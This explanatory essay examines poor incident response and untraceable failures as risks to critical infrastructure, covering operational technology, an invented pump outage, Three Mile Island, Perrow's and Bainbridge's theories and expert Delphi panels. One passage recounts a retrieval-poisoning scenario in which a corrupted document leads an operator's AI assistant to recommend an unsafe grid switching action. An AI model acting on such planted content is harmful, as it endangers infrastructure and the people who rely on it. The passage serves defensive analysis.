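# Poor incident response and untraceable failures as AI risks to critical infrastructure

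## What critical infrastructure, incident response and tracing a cause involve

Critical infrastructure means the systems and services whose loss would seriously harm essential services, lives or the functioning of the state. It includes power grids, waterworks, railways and hospitals, and computers now run much of their machinery. Governments have long worried about attackers or faulty software reaching that machinery. Another worry is that attackers will deceive staff, operators will be unable to work out what has gone wrong, and organisations will respond badly to incidents. Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Factor*, interviewed 22 experts about the years to 2040 and were surprised to find that poor response to accidents and attacks emerged as the major risk. Artificial intelligence could make this better or worse. Engineers can use it to search a night's worth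 of logs, but an attacker can use it to write a deceptive message, and a control system that relies on it may make a decision that nobody can later explain.

### What counts as critical, and what runs it

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security, gives the official definition of critical infrastructure on its *Contact Us* page. An element of infrastructure is critical if its loss or compromise could do major harm to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, taking into account possible deaths and economic or social damage. It is also critical if its loss could significantly affect national security, defence or the working of the state. Elements include equipment, networks, processes and the essential workers who operate them, such as a night-shift operator.

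When Weir and colleagues held their interviews in 2024, the UK had thirteen national infrastructure sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. Ministers added data centres later that year, giving them the same status as water and energy, according to the UK government's *Data centres* factsheet. NPSA now lists fourteen sectors, although its introduction to the list still gives the number as 13. Many things within a sector do not count as critical infrastructure. According to Weir and colleagues, the WannaCry ransomware attack on the National Health Service was a critical infrastructure incident, but a cyberattack on a school would not be.

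The computers that matter most to critical infrastructure are mostly operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, motor or breaker) changes the physical process accordingly. The guide also explains at length why office computing practices transfer badly to OT.

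One reason is age. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Many old devices lack error logging, encryption or even password protection, and may not have enough memory to add them. Another reason is that OT controls physical processes. An office technician's first step is to reboot, but rebooting a controller may halt a process that a town depends on, so owners plan outages days or weeks ahead. Security software is also unacceptable if it interferes with safety, even if it is good at stopping intruders.

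### A pump stops

Incident response means detecting, diagnosing and containing a failure or attack, then recovering and learning from it. In an invented example, a water company uses a pump to lift treated water to a hilltop tank that supplies a town's drinking water. At two in the morning, the pump stops without warning.

Much of incident response depends on preparation. Salfati and Pease (2022), in *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, start their procedure during normal operation, because data that nobody collected then will not be available when an incident occurs. They recommend keeping an up-to-date map of every device, stored copies of the controllers' programs, synchronized clocks, and a logbook of what operators do by hand. The logbook helps an investigator tell whether pressure rose because an operator closed a valve or because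 malware changed a value in the controller.

At three o'clock the night operator notices the tank level falling. This is a typical way to detect an incident. Salfati and Pease observe that physical symptoms spotted by control-room operators were among the main triggers for past cyber investigations in operational technology (OT).

Diagnosis takes the next six hours. A technician drives out to check the motor and power supply, a control engineer compares the controller's program with the stored copy, and a security analyst goes through the network traffic. Nobody yet knows what kind of event this is. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses "adverse event" for anything with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. It reserves "cybersecurity incident" for unauthorised harm or imminent harm to information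 or systems, and for breaches of law or security policy. A seized bearing is only an adverse event, while a stop command from a stolen account is an incident, but the two look the same from the control room.

Ordinary malfunctions are far more common than attacks, so if the company treats every stopped pump as a possible attack, false alarms will wear out the response team, but if it never suspects an attack, it will miss the early stages of a real one. Salfati and Pease propose that the operating and security teams keep each other informed from the first alarm and escalate in steps, until managers decide whether to declare a suspected cyber incident. They consider the number of parties the main difficulty of incident response in OT. Operators, maintenance crews, engineers and analysts all investigate at once, and the response can fail if it is unclear who has authority. A small company has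 the opposite problem, because one person holds several of these jobs.

Containment means stopping the problem from spreading, here by cutting remote access and running the station by hand. By nine the team knows the cause. The team needs five more hours to remove it and safely restart the pump, so water flows again at two in the afternoon. The operators then watch the station more closely than usual for a while. Afterwards the team writes down what it learned and changes the equipment or the procedures.

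The investigators need time to study the evidence, but the owner wants the pump running. Restarting the controller may restore the supply but also erase the only trace of what happened. Salfati and Pease recommend that the company gather data before an incident, automate what it can during one, and do the slow analysis in a separate laboratory. They also acknowledge that management sometimes declares an incident over while issues remain unresolved.

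Recovering from a serious attack within twelve hours would be a good result. When NIST published the previous edition of its response guide in 2012, organisations usually recovered from incidents within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them.

The team looks for the root cause, which is the fault or condition whose removal would have prevented the incident. There may be several. Perhaps the bearing seized because nobody greased it, and nobody greased it because the company had halved its site visits. Or perhaps the incident began with phishing, which means deceiving a person by message or call into giving access or information, or into running malicious software. For example, a contractor types a password into a false login page, and a stranger uses it to stop the pump.

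### Four ways to lose the cause

A failure is untraceable if nobody can use the existing records to find its cause, or to find it in time to help. The pump failure could become untraceable in four ways, and a different remedy would help in each.

The simplest reason a failure can't be traced is that no record of it exists. If a fifteen-year-old controller keeps no error log and loses its memory on restart, for example, even better analysts could not recover the missing data the next morning. Rules do not necessarily prevent this. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) points out that standards for operational technology (OT) stress preserving evidence without specifying what data to capture. Guidance for office systems defines what a report should contain but doesn't account for OT's constraints.

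Even if the company has excellent logs, a failure can be hard to trace when several conditions interact. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads slightly high, rain slows the radio link to the station, and a recent update has shortened the time the controller waits for a fresh reading before it falls back on the last one. Each condition is harmless alone, but one night they combine so that the controller registers a full tank and stops the pump. By morning the rain has passed and the pump works normally when tested. Removing any one of the three conditions would have prevented the stop, so all three are root causes, though none looks like a fault by itself. Studying the data in a laboratory may not settle the matter either. Salfati and Pease note that a controller's behaviour can be hard to understand without watching its signals live.

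A third possibility is that an accident and an attack would leave the same traces. On 10 November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into a water district's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, heard of the claim six days later, sent people to the site, and with the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion (*Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, 2011). The Russian address was genuine, though. A Homeland Security official confirmed to The Washington Times (2011) that a contractor on a personal trip to Russia had logged in from there to do some work. The logs correctly recorded where the connection came from, but people took it for an attack because they did not know who had logged in or why. A phished password would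 cause the reverse mistake, because a hostile login would look like a contractor's. ICS-CERT had ruled out an intrusion by 23 November, but it was still looking for the reason the pump failed.

Finally, suppose the stop command came from a machine-learning model that schedules the company's pumps to save electricity. The engineers have the command, its exact time and every input, but not the reason for it. If they kept the right version of the model, they can feed in the same inputs and get the same command. That does not tell them whether the model responded sensibly to unusual conditions that night, had drifted as the town's water use changed, or had a flaw that will stop other pumps next week. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the US and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with partners in several other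 countries, lists this lack of explainability as a separate risk. The agencies expect it to lengthen recovery and make troubleshooting harder, among other effects.

The same agencies place predictive models, such as those that schedule pumps, in the operational layers of a plant, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly in its business systems. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so even the replay may give a different result. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues that existing response frameworks, including NIST's, do not adequately deal with "unobservable decision rationales". NIST seems to accept at least part of this criticism, since its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating its response guidelines and improving evidence collection as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the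 US government's newer term.

### What an hour of diagnosis is worth

A crude model shows why tracing a cause deserves this much attention:

harm per year = incidents per year × cost per hour × (hours to detect + hours to diagnose + hours to restore)

Suppose the pump stops twice a year and each stop goes like the night above, with 1 hour to detect, 6 to diagnose and 5 to restore. The outages then total 24 hours a year. Halving diagnosis time would shorten each stop to 9 hours and reduce the yearly total to 18. Preventing a quarter of the stops would also reduce it to 18 (1.5 × 12). In general, halving diagnosis time saves as much time as preventing a percentage of incidents equal to half the percentage of the outage spent on diagnosis, which here is half of 50%, or 25%.

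That share can be tiny. If an attack destroys equipment and restoration takes six weeks, about 1,000 hours, then cutting diagnosis from six hours to three saves roughly 0.3 per cent. Faster diagnosis can also matter more than the formula suggests, because some hours of an outage do more harm than others. If the hilltop tank holds eight hours of water, the town goes without water for four hours of a twelve-hour stop but only one hour of a nine-hour stop, so halving diagnosis time removes three quarters of the harm. Harm can also grow as a failure spreads. NIST describes how the loss of a radio network used to supervise a power grid could lead to a large blackout and then disrupt oil, gas and water. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part causes others to fail.

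A company with a spare pump has a decent argument for skipping diagnosis. If it can switch the spare on within an hour of noticing the stop, each outage lasts two hours, and the unexplained fault could recur twelve times a year before total downtime got back to 24 hours. Skipping diagnosis is probably the right policy for a worn part, but it is a terrible one if the cause is an intruder who still has the password or a design flaw that the spare pump shares.

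### What "human factors dominate" could mean

Strictly, human factors are the fit between people's abilities and their tools, tasks and organisations. People who say that human factors dominate the risk to infrastructure may mean any of three things.

One claim is that experts rank human factors first. Weir and colleagues have evidence of such rankings, which shows what informed people expect. Another claim is that human factors start most incidents, which has to be tested by counting incidents. The count depends on how far back investigators look. For example, an ungreased bearing may be recorded as equipment failure, technician error or cost-cutting by management. The count also leaves out whatever makes an incident worse once it has begun. For this reason, Weir and colleagues separate the causes of an incident from its "magnifiers", and they describe the response as a key part of what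 makes an event "major".

Fixing human factors could reduce harm the most even if people start only a minority of incidents. Imagine ten incidents a year that last twelve hours each, eight caused by worn equipment and two by deceived staff. Preventing both deceptions would save 24 hours, as would preventing a quarter of the equipment faults. If diagnosis takes six of the twelve hours, halving it with clearer alarms and regular drills would save 30 hours across all ten incidents.

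Even if deceived staff started nearly every incident, the best remedy might still be hardware, such as a login key that makes a stolen password useless. A utility deciding how to spend its money mainly needs to know which remedy would help most. Rankings and counts of causes cannot show this, because that requires comparing what happens with and without the remedy.

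## Theories of why complex systems are hard to diagnose and control

The pump that stopped because three harmless conditions coincided is a small example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system accident. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* centres on the near disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow claimed that some technologies will keep producing system accidents however hard people try to be safe.

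### Perrow's argument

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, gives the argument in a form short enough to set out as steps:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings.
2. Builders know this, so they add safeguards such as backups, buffers and alarms.
3. Where parts connect in ways that are hard to see, two or more small failures will occasionally interact as nobody foresaw. The safeguards do not cover the combination, and the operators cannot make sense of it.
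4. If the system also has no slack, the failure spreads before anyone works it out.
5. A system with both properties will therefore have such an accident sooner or later, though perhaps very rarely.

Perrow calls the hidden connections interactive complexity. They arise when parts sit close together, share a component, feed back into one another or can be monitored only through indirect readings. A fault in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, but it might in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. He calls the lack of slack tight coupling, which means that the process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and the only substitutes are those the designers built in.

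Complexity hides the cause of a failure, and tight coupling takes away the time needed to find it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can generally understand why one failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if it loses a lecturer, it can find another. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow also includes hospitals in this group. He classed power grids as tightly coupled.

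An accident can be inevitable and still be very rare, however. If a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a system accident each year, it has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, chance of at least one in a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, the chance over a century is about 1 per cent. Both plants will eventually have an accident, but a regulator should treat them very differently, and knowing that an accident is inevitable doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. Perrow considers system accidents rare. He writes that Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes.

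### Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but the core still gave off heat and had to stay covered with water. A relief valve had opened because pressure had risen. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

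| What the operators saw | What they took it to mean | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light went out | The valve had closed | The controls had told it to close, but it was stuck open |
| The emergency feedwater pumps were running | Water was reaching the steam generators | Two closed valves kept the water out for eight minutes |
| The water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor | The reactor had plenty of water, perhaps too much | Water was escaping, and steam forming in the reactor was pushing the level up |
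| The pipe below the relief valve was hot | The valve had a slight leak, as usual, or the pipe was still cooling | Steam and water were pouring through it |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently | The pumps might break, so the operators switched them off | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The rising water level did the most harm, because the operators had been trained to fear overfilling the system. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open. Meanwhile, more than a hundred alarms went off, the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them ran more than an hour behind.

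Perrow counts four failures, any of which the operators could have handled separately. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He credits someone who had just arrived with the insight that saved the rest of the core, though nobody is quite sure who it was. One operator testified that an incoming supervisor suggested closing the backup valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

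The accident fits the first half of Perrow's theory better than the second. Closing that one backup valve at any point in the first hour would have ended the trouble, so the operators had time to act but did not understand what was happening. The combination was also probably foreseeable, and the accident looks more like a failure to learn from an earlier incident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency water. According to the President's Commission, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do.

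Investigators could reconstruct much of the accident because the manufacturer had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and happened to leave it in place. The regulator did not require a recorder.

### Can a good organisation escape the argument?

Perrow doubted that better management would help, because he thought an organisation could hardly have both central and local control. Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But if the system is also complex, it needs local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures.

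*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes organisations that seemed to run complex systems safely: air traffic control, the grid run by the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on US aircraft carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations if they see a danger, and nobody is punished for being wrong. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so. This turnover forces the ship to train people constantly and keeps them from growing complacent, although it might be expected to make the ship less safe. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew still got through a demanding exercise, but at visibly higher risk.

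This work became known as high reliability theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) replies that its examples lack the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft that leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. These cases therefore support Perrow. The objection works less well for the power grid, given how Perrow himself classified grids, so Pacific Gas & Electric's record is harder to dismiss.

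Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow's pessimism. Perrow argued that safety measures add complexity and so cause new accidents. For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues reply that this is only an argument against adding more devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or loosen the links between its parts, all of which reduce complexity. This seems right, and it means that Perrow's theory can help engineers decide what to change rather than just predict that accidents will happen, though the changes make systems somewhat less efficient.

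To use the list, an engineer has to know how complex or tightly coupled a system is. Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow defined these terms too poorly to settle which accidents the theory covers. Silvast and Kelman add in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (2013) that a long safe record cannot refute the theory, since an accident could still happen, and that analysts can change whether an accident counts by redrawing the system's boundary.

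Researchers have tested parts of normal accident theory. Frederick Wolf built an index of complexity for oil refineries by counting their processing units, pipes and junctions, and found more fires, explosions and chemical releases at refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, also found a statistically significant link between reliability and available resources in a sample of 70 US refineries. Wolf's index applies only to refineries, but Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried a more general approach. He asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting controller. They found the complex version harder to predict, observe and use, and five of his fifteen measures of the controller's internal structure correlated with their ratings.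 These results support the claim that complexity confuses the people using a system, at least for a lighting controller, but the study did not test whether that confusion leads to accidents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Perrow attributes operators' confusion to how the plant is built. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added that automation makes operators less able to cope. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers people unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

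Taking over from automation requires skills that operators no longer practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like a novice, and will be taking over when something is already wrong. Operators also lose knowledge of how the plant behaves, because they gain that knowledge by operating the plant and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

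An operator who takes over suddenly also does not understand the current situation. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Even highly motivated people cannot closely watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody must notice when an alarm has failed. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

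Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. For example, a controller might keep a hilltop tank full by running a worn pump a little longer each night. The water level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor their own behaviour for unusual changes, such as the pump's longer running time, and that they fail in obvious ways.

She is open to computer help. In the studies she reviewed, an autopilot worsened performance when a person had one simple thing to control but improved it in a busy simulated cockpit, which suggests that help is most useful when people are overloaded. She says a computer could advise on underlying causes, but warns that operators who follow advice react more slowly and get no practice in thinking for themselves. She also concludes that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training,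 because their operators rarely have to step in.

### "Human error" as a starting point

The operators at Three Mile Island made an error when they turned down the cooling water. *It is time to talk about people* describes the psychologist James Reason's distinction between two ways of explaining such errors. The person approach blames whoever was closest to the mistake. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organisations, and looks for the weaknesses that let an error through. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, some made by people on the spot and others by earlier decisions about design or management, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

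Dekker's *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47* recounts how two researchers after the Second World War studied pilots who confused the flap and landing gear handles, which looked and felt alike and sat side by side. The label "pilot error" was accurate, but it could lead people to retrain the pilots, when a differently shaped handle would help every pilot. Woods and Dekker therefore write in *Behind Human Error* that the label is "no explanation and no guide to countermeasures".

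This is a problem for any claim that humans cause most incidents. Like the ungreased bearing, Three Mile Island fits several categories, from a stuck valve to an ignored warning. The President's Commission called the fundamental problems "people-related", but explained that it meant the companies, their procedures and the regulator as well as individuals. The claim may be false if human causes are defined narrowly. With a definition as broad as the Commission's, it is true but useless, because people cause nearly every failure of anything they build.

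Perrow points out another weakness in counts of causes. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody checks the plants that had A and B but no accident. If operators ignored an alarm before 80 per cent of accidents, that figure means little unless investigators also know how often operators ignore alarms when no accident follows. The counts also omit failures that people caught before they led to accidents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability, although their procedures and automation depend on it.

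Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The Complexity of Failure*, question the assumption that an investigation can produce one "true story" of an accident. Their argument is a fair warning against stopping at the first culprit, but it should not discourage anyone from investigating. People can disagree about who was to blame at Three Mile Island and still agree that a light showing the valve's real position would have helped.

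### What the theories predict about AI

On Perrow's account, whether AI makes a plant harder to diagnose should depend on what the company uses it for. A model that adjusts pumps or switches by itself adds feedback loops and a component that its owners only partly understand, and it acts faster than they can. The theory predicts more hard-to-explain failures in this case, even if ordinary failures become rarer. A model that only reads logs and suggests causes adds much less difficulty, because staff can switch it off without interrupting the water supply.

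At Three Mile Island, such a model might have suggested an open valve long before anyone closed it, by checking the plant's readings against each other. It would have received the same misleading light signal, but also readings showing a hot drain pipe and falling pressure with a rising water level, and, eleven minutes in, an alarm for water in the containment building's sump. However, it would have had to recognize this pattern, and the people who knew the pattern in 1979 had not passed it on.

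Bainbridge's theory predicts a harm from automation that takes years to appear. Suppose a water company has ten faults a year, eight that take an hour each to diagnose and two that take six, for a total of 20 hours. An AI system that diagnoses the eight easy ones instantly cuts the total to 12. But engineers also kept in practice by diagnosing the easy faults. If lack of practice pushes the hard ones above ten hours each, the company spends more time on diagnosis than it did before. Experiments on skill loss and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can show whether the effect is close to that large. The remedy would be to have engineers diagnose some easy faults themselves. High reliability theory likewise predicts better results where staff keep training and anyone may halt the machine.

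### How a failure might spread

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them, in critical infrastructure. They describe four ways in which AI could help a failure spread:

- **Software links.** AI can connect systems that have no physical connection. A manipulated demand forecast, for example, could lead a grid to schedule the wrong generation and trip its protective equipment.
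- **Speed.** Physical failures may spread over hours, while automated decisions can pass an error along before an operator has time to investigate.
- **Shared models.** If many operators rely on one model or supplier, a single compromise can reach them all at once. Engineers call simultaneous failures of this kind common mode failures.
- **Protective systems.** AI meant to dampen a disturbance can amplify it, if an attacker exploits the way it decides or if several such systems react to each other.

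Thapa and colleagues give the example of a grid company whose staff use an AI assistant to search manuals and past incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. A tired operator accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same bad information, which delays the diagnosis. The operator had the authority to refuse throughout. Thapa and colleagues call this nominal control and distinguish it from effective control, which also requires the time and information to use that authority. The operator has the same impossible monitoring job that Bainbridge described, but with a more persuasive machine to monitor.

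Their main remedy resembles the decoupling that Dulac and colleagues recommend. They want operators to limit what an AI system may do and connect to, require human approval for risky actions, and keep a way to undo changes. They also think AI could help defenders sort alerts, investigate anomalies and train operators. They would judge a detector by the time from the start of an incident to its containment, because a fast alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it.

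It is unclear how likely these cascades are. Only 23 of the 226 sources dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence, and the reviewers call the evidence sparse. The year 2000 date change is an encouraging precedent. Computers all over the world shared a flaw in how they stored dates, and many did fail, but Perrow concedes that the failures stayed isolated and that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. However, companies had spent heavily on repairs and had staff watching for trouble at midnight. They would probably not know in advance when a flaw in a shared AI model would cause failures.

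## What expert panels have forecast

Few records exist of AI spreading a failure through infrastructure, so much of the argument about it relies on what experts expect. Researchers often collect those expectations with a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which experts answer over several rounds and see the earlier answers before each new one. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with an eminent one. Repeating the questions lets participants clear up misunderstandings and change their minds when someone else has a better argument.

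A Delphi study can show what informed people worry about, why, and how widely they share the worry, but not that they are right. Experts who read the same reports and attend the same conferences may all make the same mistake, and seeing one another's answers can make them more confident in it. The results also depend on the options the researchers offer, and this probably explains much of the apparent disagreement between panels about AI.

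### Accidents that look like crimes

For *Interlinked Computing in 2040*, Weir, Dyson and colleagues (2024) consulted twelve people who follow technology for a living. Most were futurists or technology executives, but the group also included a smart-grid researcher and a journalist who covers smartphones. Interviews with nine of them produced 36 forecasts, from which the researchers chose five that seemed of general interest. One was that by 2040 people would be less able to tell accidents from criminal incidents because computer systems would be decentralised and complex.

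The chief technology officer of a large software company gave the main reason, arguing that when systems owned by several organisations depend on each other, cascading failures become more likely and root causes harder to find, because the organisations share less information. Suppose one company owns a town's pump, another runs the radio link to it and a third supplies the scheduling software. If the pump stops, each company may have logs showing that its own part behaved normally, but nobody has all three sets. A contract requiring the companies to pool their logs might help more here than a simpler design, although Perrow would look for hidden connections between the parts. The smart-grid researcher added that few people in critical infrastructure know how to analyse root causes.

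Support for this forecast is thin. Only seven of the twelve had an opinion on it, and five of those agreed with it. If all seven had decided by tossing a coin, five or more would have agreed with it about 23 per cent of the time. The original wording predicted that organisations would have "less ability" to tell the two apart, but Weir and colleagues put it more strongly in their conclusion, writing that organisations would become "unable" to do so. By contrast, all twelve agreed that competition would lead developers to cut corners on AI safety. Two thought it reasonable to expect an AI disaster with a million deaths by 2040.

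Weir and colleagues defend forecasting by pointing to its record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a long list of predictions for the year 2000, and a later review judged that 81 per cent of those about communications and computers had come true, against 18 per cent for aerospace. The computing record is decent, but it is little evidence that the forecast on accidents and crimes is reliable. Kahn and Wiener extrapolated from history and worked out which developments could occur together, rather than running a Delphi study, and their successful predictions were about which technologies would exist. It is probably harder to predict which of a technology's many risks will do the most harm.

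### Twenty-two experts and nineteen risks

Charles Weir of Lancaster University also led the 2025 study of UK infrastructure, which had a more specialised panel. Weir and colleagues approached 40 people and recruited 22, of whom 17 worked in the UK, four in North America and one in Austria. They looked for people with at least five years' experience in an infrastructure field whose current work involved both cybersecurity and the future. Twelve were academics, and the others included government scientists, consultants on operational technology (OT) and a human factors specialist from the rail industry.

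Each expert gave a one-hour interview between January and March 2024. Two researchers separately labelled the ideas in every transcript, then agreed on a list of 49 themes, 19 of which were risks. They condensed the results into a report of about 2,000 words and sent it to the experts. Between April and June, each expert marked how far they agreed with every statement, ranked their top five risks and remedies, and spent half an hour explaining any disagreement. The researchers kept the nine risks that came before a drop in average priority and revised the descriptions in response to the comments. In September, four of the experts and three government specialists held a workshop on how the trends, risks and remedies were related.

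The nine surviving risks, in the order the study lists them, were:

1. poor response to accidents or attacks
2. attacks via humans, such as insiders, weak passwords and manipulated staff
3. cascading problems
4. supply chain problems in software and hardware
5. sociotechnical errors, in which badly designed systems lead well-meaning people into mistakes
6. breakdown of electricity, telecommunications or the internet
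7. attacks on OT
8. AI-based phishing, including "whaling", which targets prominent people
9. common mode failures

The entry on cascading problems shows how the rewriting worked. The draft predicted that greater interconnection would sometimes let minor problems escalate into vital parts of a system. Twelve experts strongly agreed, six somewhat agreed and two somewhat disagreed. The doubters commented, among other things, that such problems already exist, that they might be no bigger in 2040, and that companies are becoming more resilient. The researchers then specified that the extra connections would come from the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices). The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it is hard to deny that minor problems will *sometimes* escalate, and the experts did not have to estimate how often.

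### Why poor response came first

The experts expected organisations to find it increasingly hard to identify and respond to incidents, for three reasons. The first was human and organisational: staff lack training, do not share key information and trust bad data, while governments have not led preparations and the systems suit their users poorly. The second was that attackers would find new methods. The third was that AI tools meant to show operators what is happening, or advise them what to do, would have faults. Thapa and colleagues' grid operator, misled by a corrupted AI assistant, would be an example. The top-ranked risk therefore includes AI, although its title does not mention it.

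Weir and colleagues class poor response as a magnifier of incidents rather than a cause, which probably helped it rank first. People who mainly fear storms will disagree about causes with people who mainly fear ransomware, but both can rank poor response highly. The workshop groups did not link poor response to any particular trend, which the researchers explain by saying that all the trends make it worse. The ranking is therefore consistent with people starting only a small minority of incidents.

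The workshop's case study, a disastrous failure of the rail network's software, shows how magnification might work. In Lancaster University's *Spreading the Message about Critical National Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, Weir describes what happens when trains stop for any length of time. Passengers panic or fall ill, and some have to leave the train, so the operator must cut power to the track. Stopped freight trains delay food deliveries. Staff, now under great stress, make worse decisions with the railway's control software. Getting stranded people home may be harder than repairing the software.

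Participants also observed that an incident called a "cyberattack" attracts more support than one called an "accident". An organisation that does not know what went wrong therefore has an incentive to suspect an attacker. If the futurists were right that accidents and crimes will become harder to tell apart, official counts of attacks could rise without any increase in actual attacks.

The panel did not list difficulty of diagnosis as a separate top risk, but it is part of two others. Under poor response, experts expected trouble "identifying and responding". Under cascading problems, they worried that complexity would hide vulnerabilities before a failure, which is different from being unable to trace the cause afterwards. The panel's findings support the claim that organisations will respond badly much more directly than the claim that nobody will be able to find out what happened.

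### Where AI ranked

Weir and colleagues had expected AI to dominate the results. Nearly every participant talked about it, but AI phishing was the only AI-specific risk to make the final list, where it ranked eighth. The risks cut included unpredictable AI, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and AI poisoning, which means corrupting a system through the data it learns from. The experts also gave low priority to quantum computers that break encryption.

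The researchers attribute the ranking to the experts' assumption that research and regulation already under way would deal with most AI threats. The questions asked about future changes, and poor response stood out because hardly anyone seemed to be working on it. If this is correct, the ranking shows where the experts wanted additional effort, which is useful to a research funder. It does not show that they expected less harm from AI, because they could have ranked even an enormous risk low if they believed others were already dealing with it.

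The low ranking of AI depends on that belief, which was also a forecast. The second interviews ended in June 2024, and AI has since been used in attacks on infrastructure, so a panel might be less confident today.

The way the researchers divided up the risks could also have affected the ranking. Suppose each expert votes for one risk. Eight fear AI most but split evenly between four AI risks, while five choose poor response. Poor response then beats each AI risk by five votes to two, even though more experts fear AI. The real survey let participants list five risks, so someone worried about AI could have chosen several AI items, which would weaken this effect but not necessarily remove it. Poor response was also a very broad item that covered untrained staff, cleverer attackers and faulty AI advice. Deepfakes counted towards attacks via humans, which ranked second. Eighth place for AI phishing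 therefore understates how much AI figured in the experts' worries.

### Who answered, and what prompted them

The researchers recruited ten of the 22 experts through colleagues, seven through other participants and only five directly. Referral makes sense for a sensitive subject, since people are more likely to talk about weaknesses in the power grid to someone a colleague vouches for. But people may refer others who think as they do. Weir and colleagues used many sources of referral to limit this, but the finished panel still leaned towards their main finding. Four participants had resilience in their job descriptions, one specialised in emergency management and another in human factors, so all six were very likely to think that the response to incidents matters.

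The panel also covered the sectors unevenly. The study focused mainly on civil nuclear, communications, energy and health, but only four participants had expertise in health, compared with seven in defence and six in transport. Chemicals, finance, food, space and water, five of the UK's thirteen sectors at the time, had no specialist. Thirteen participants had worked across sectors and may have known something about these five, but the ranking is a weak guide for a water company, for example, because no water specialist helped produce it. No participant's description mentions running a control room.

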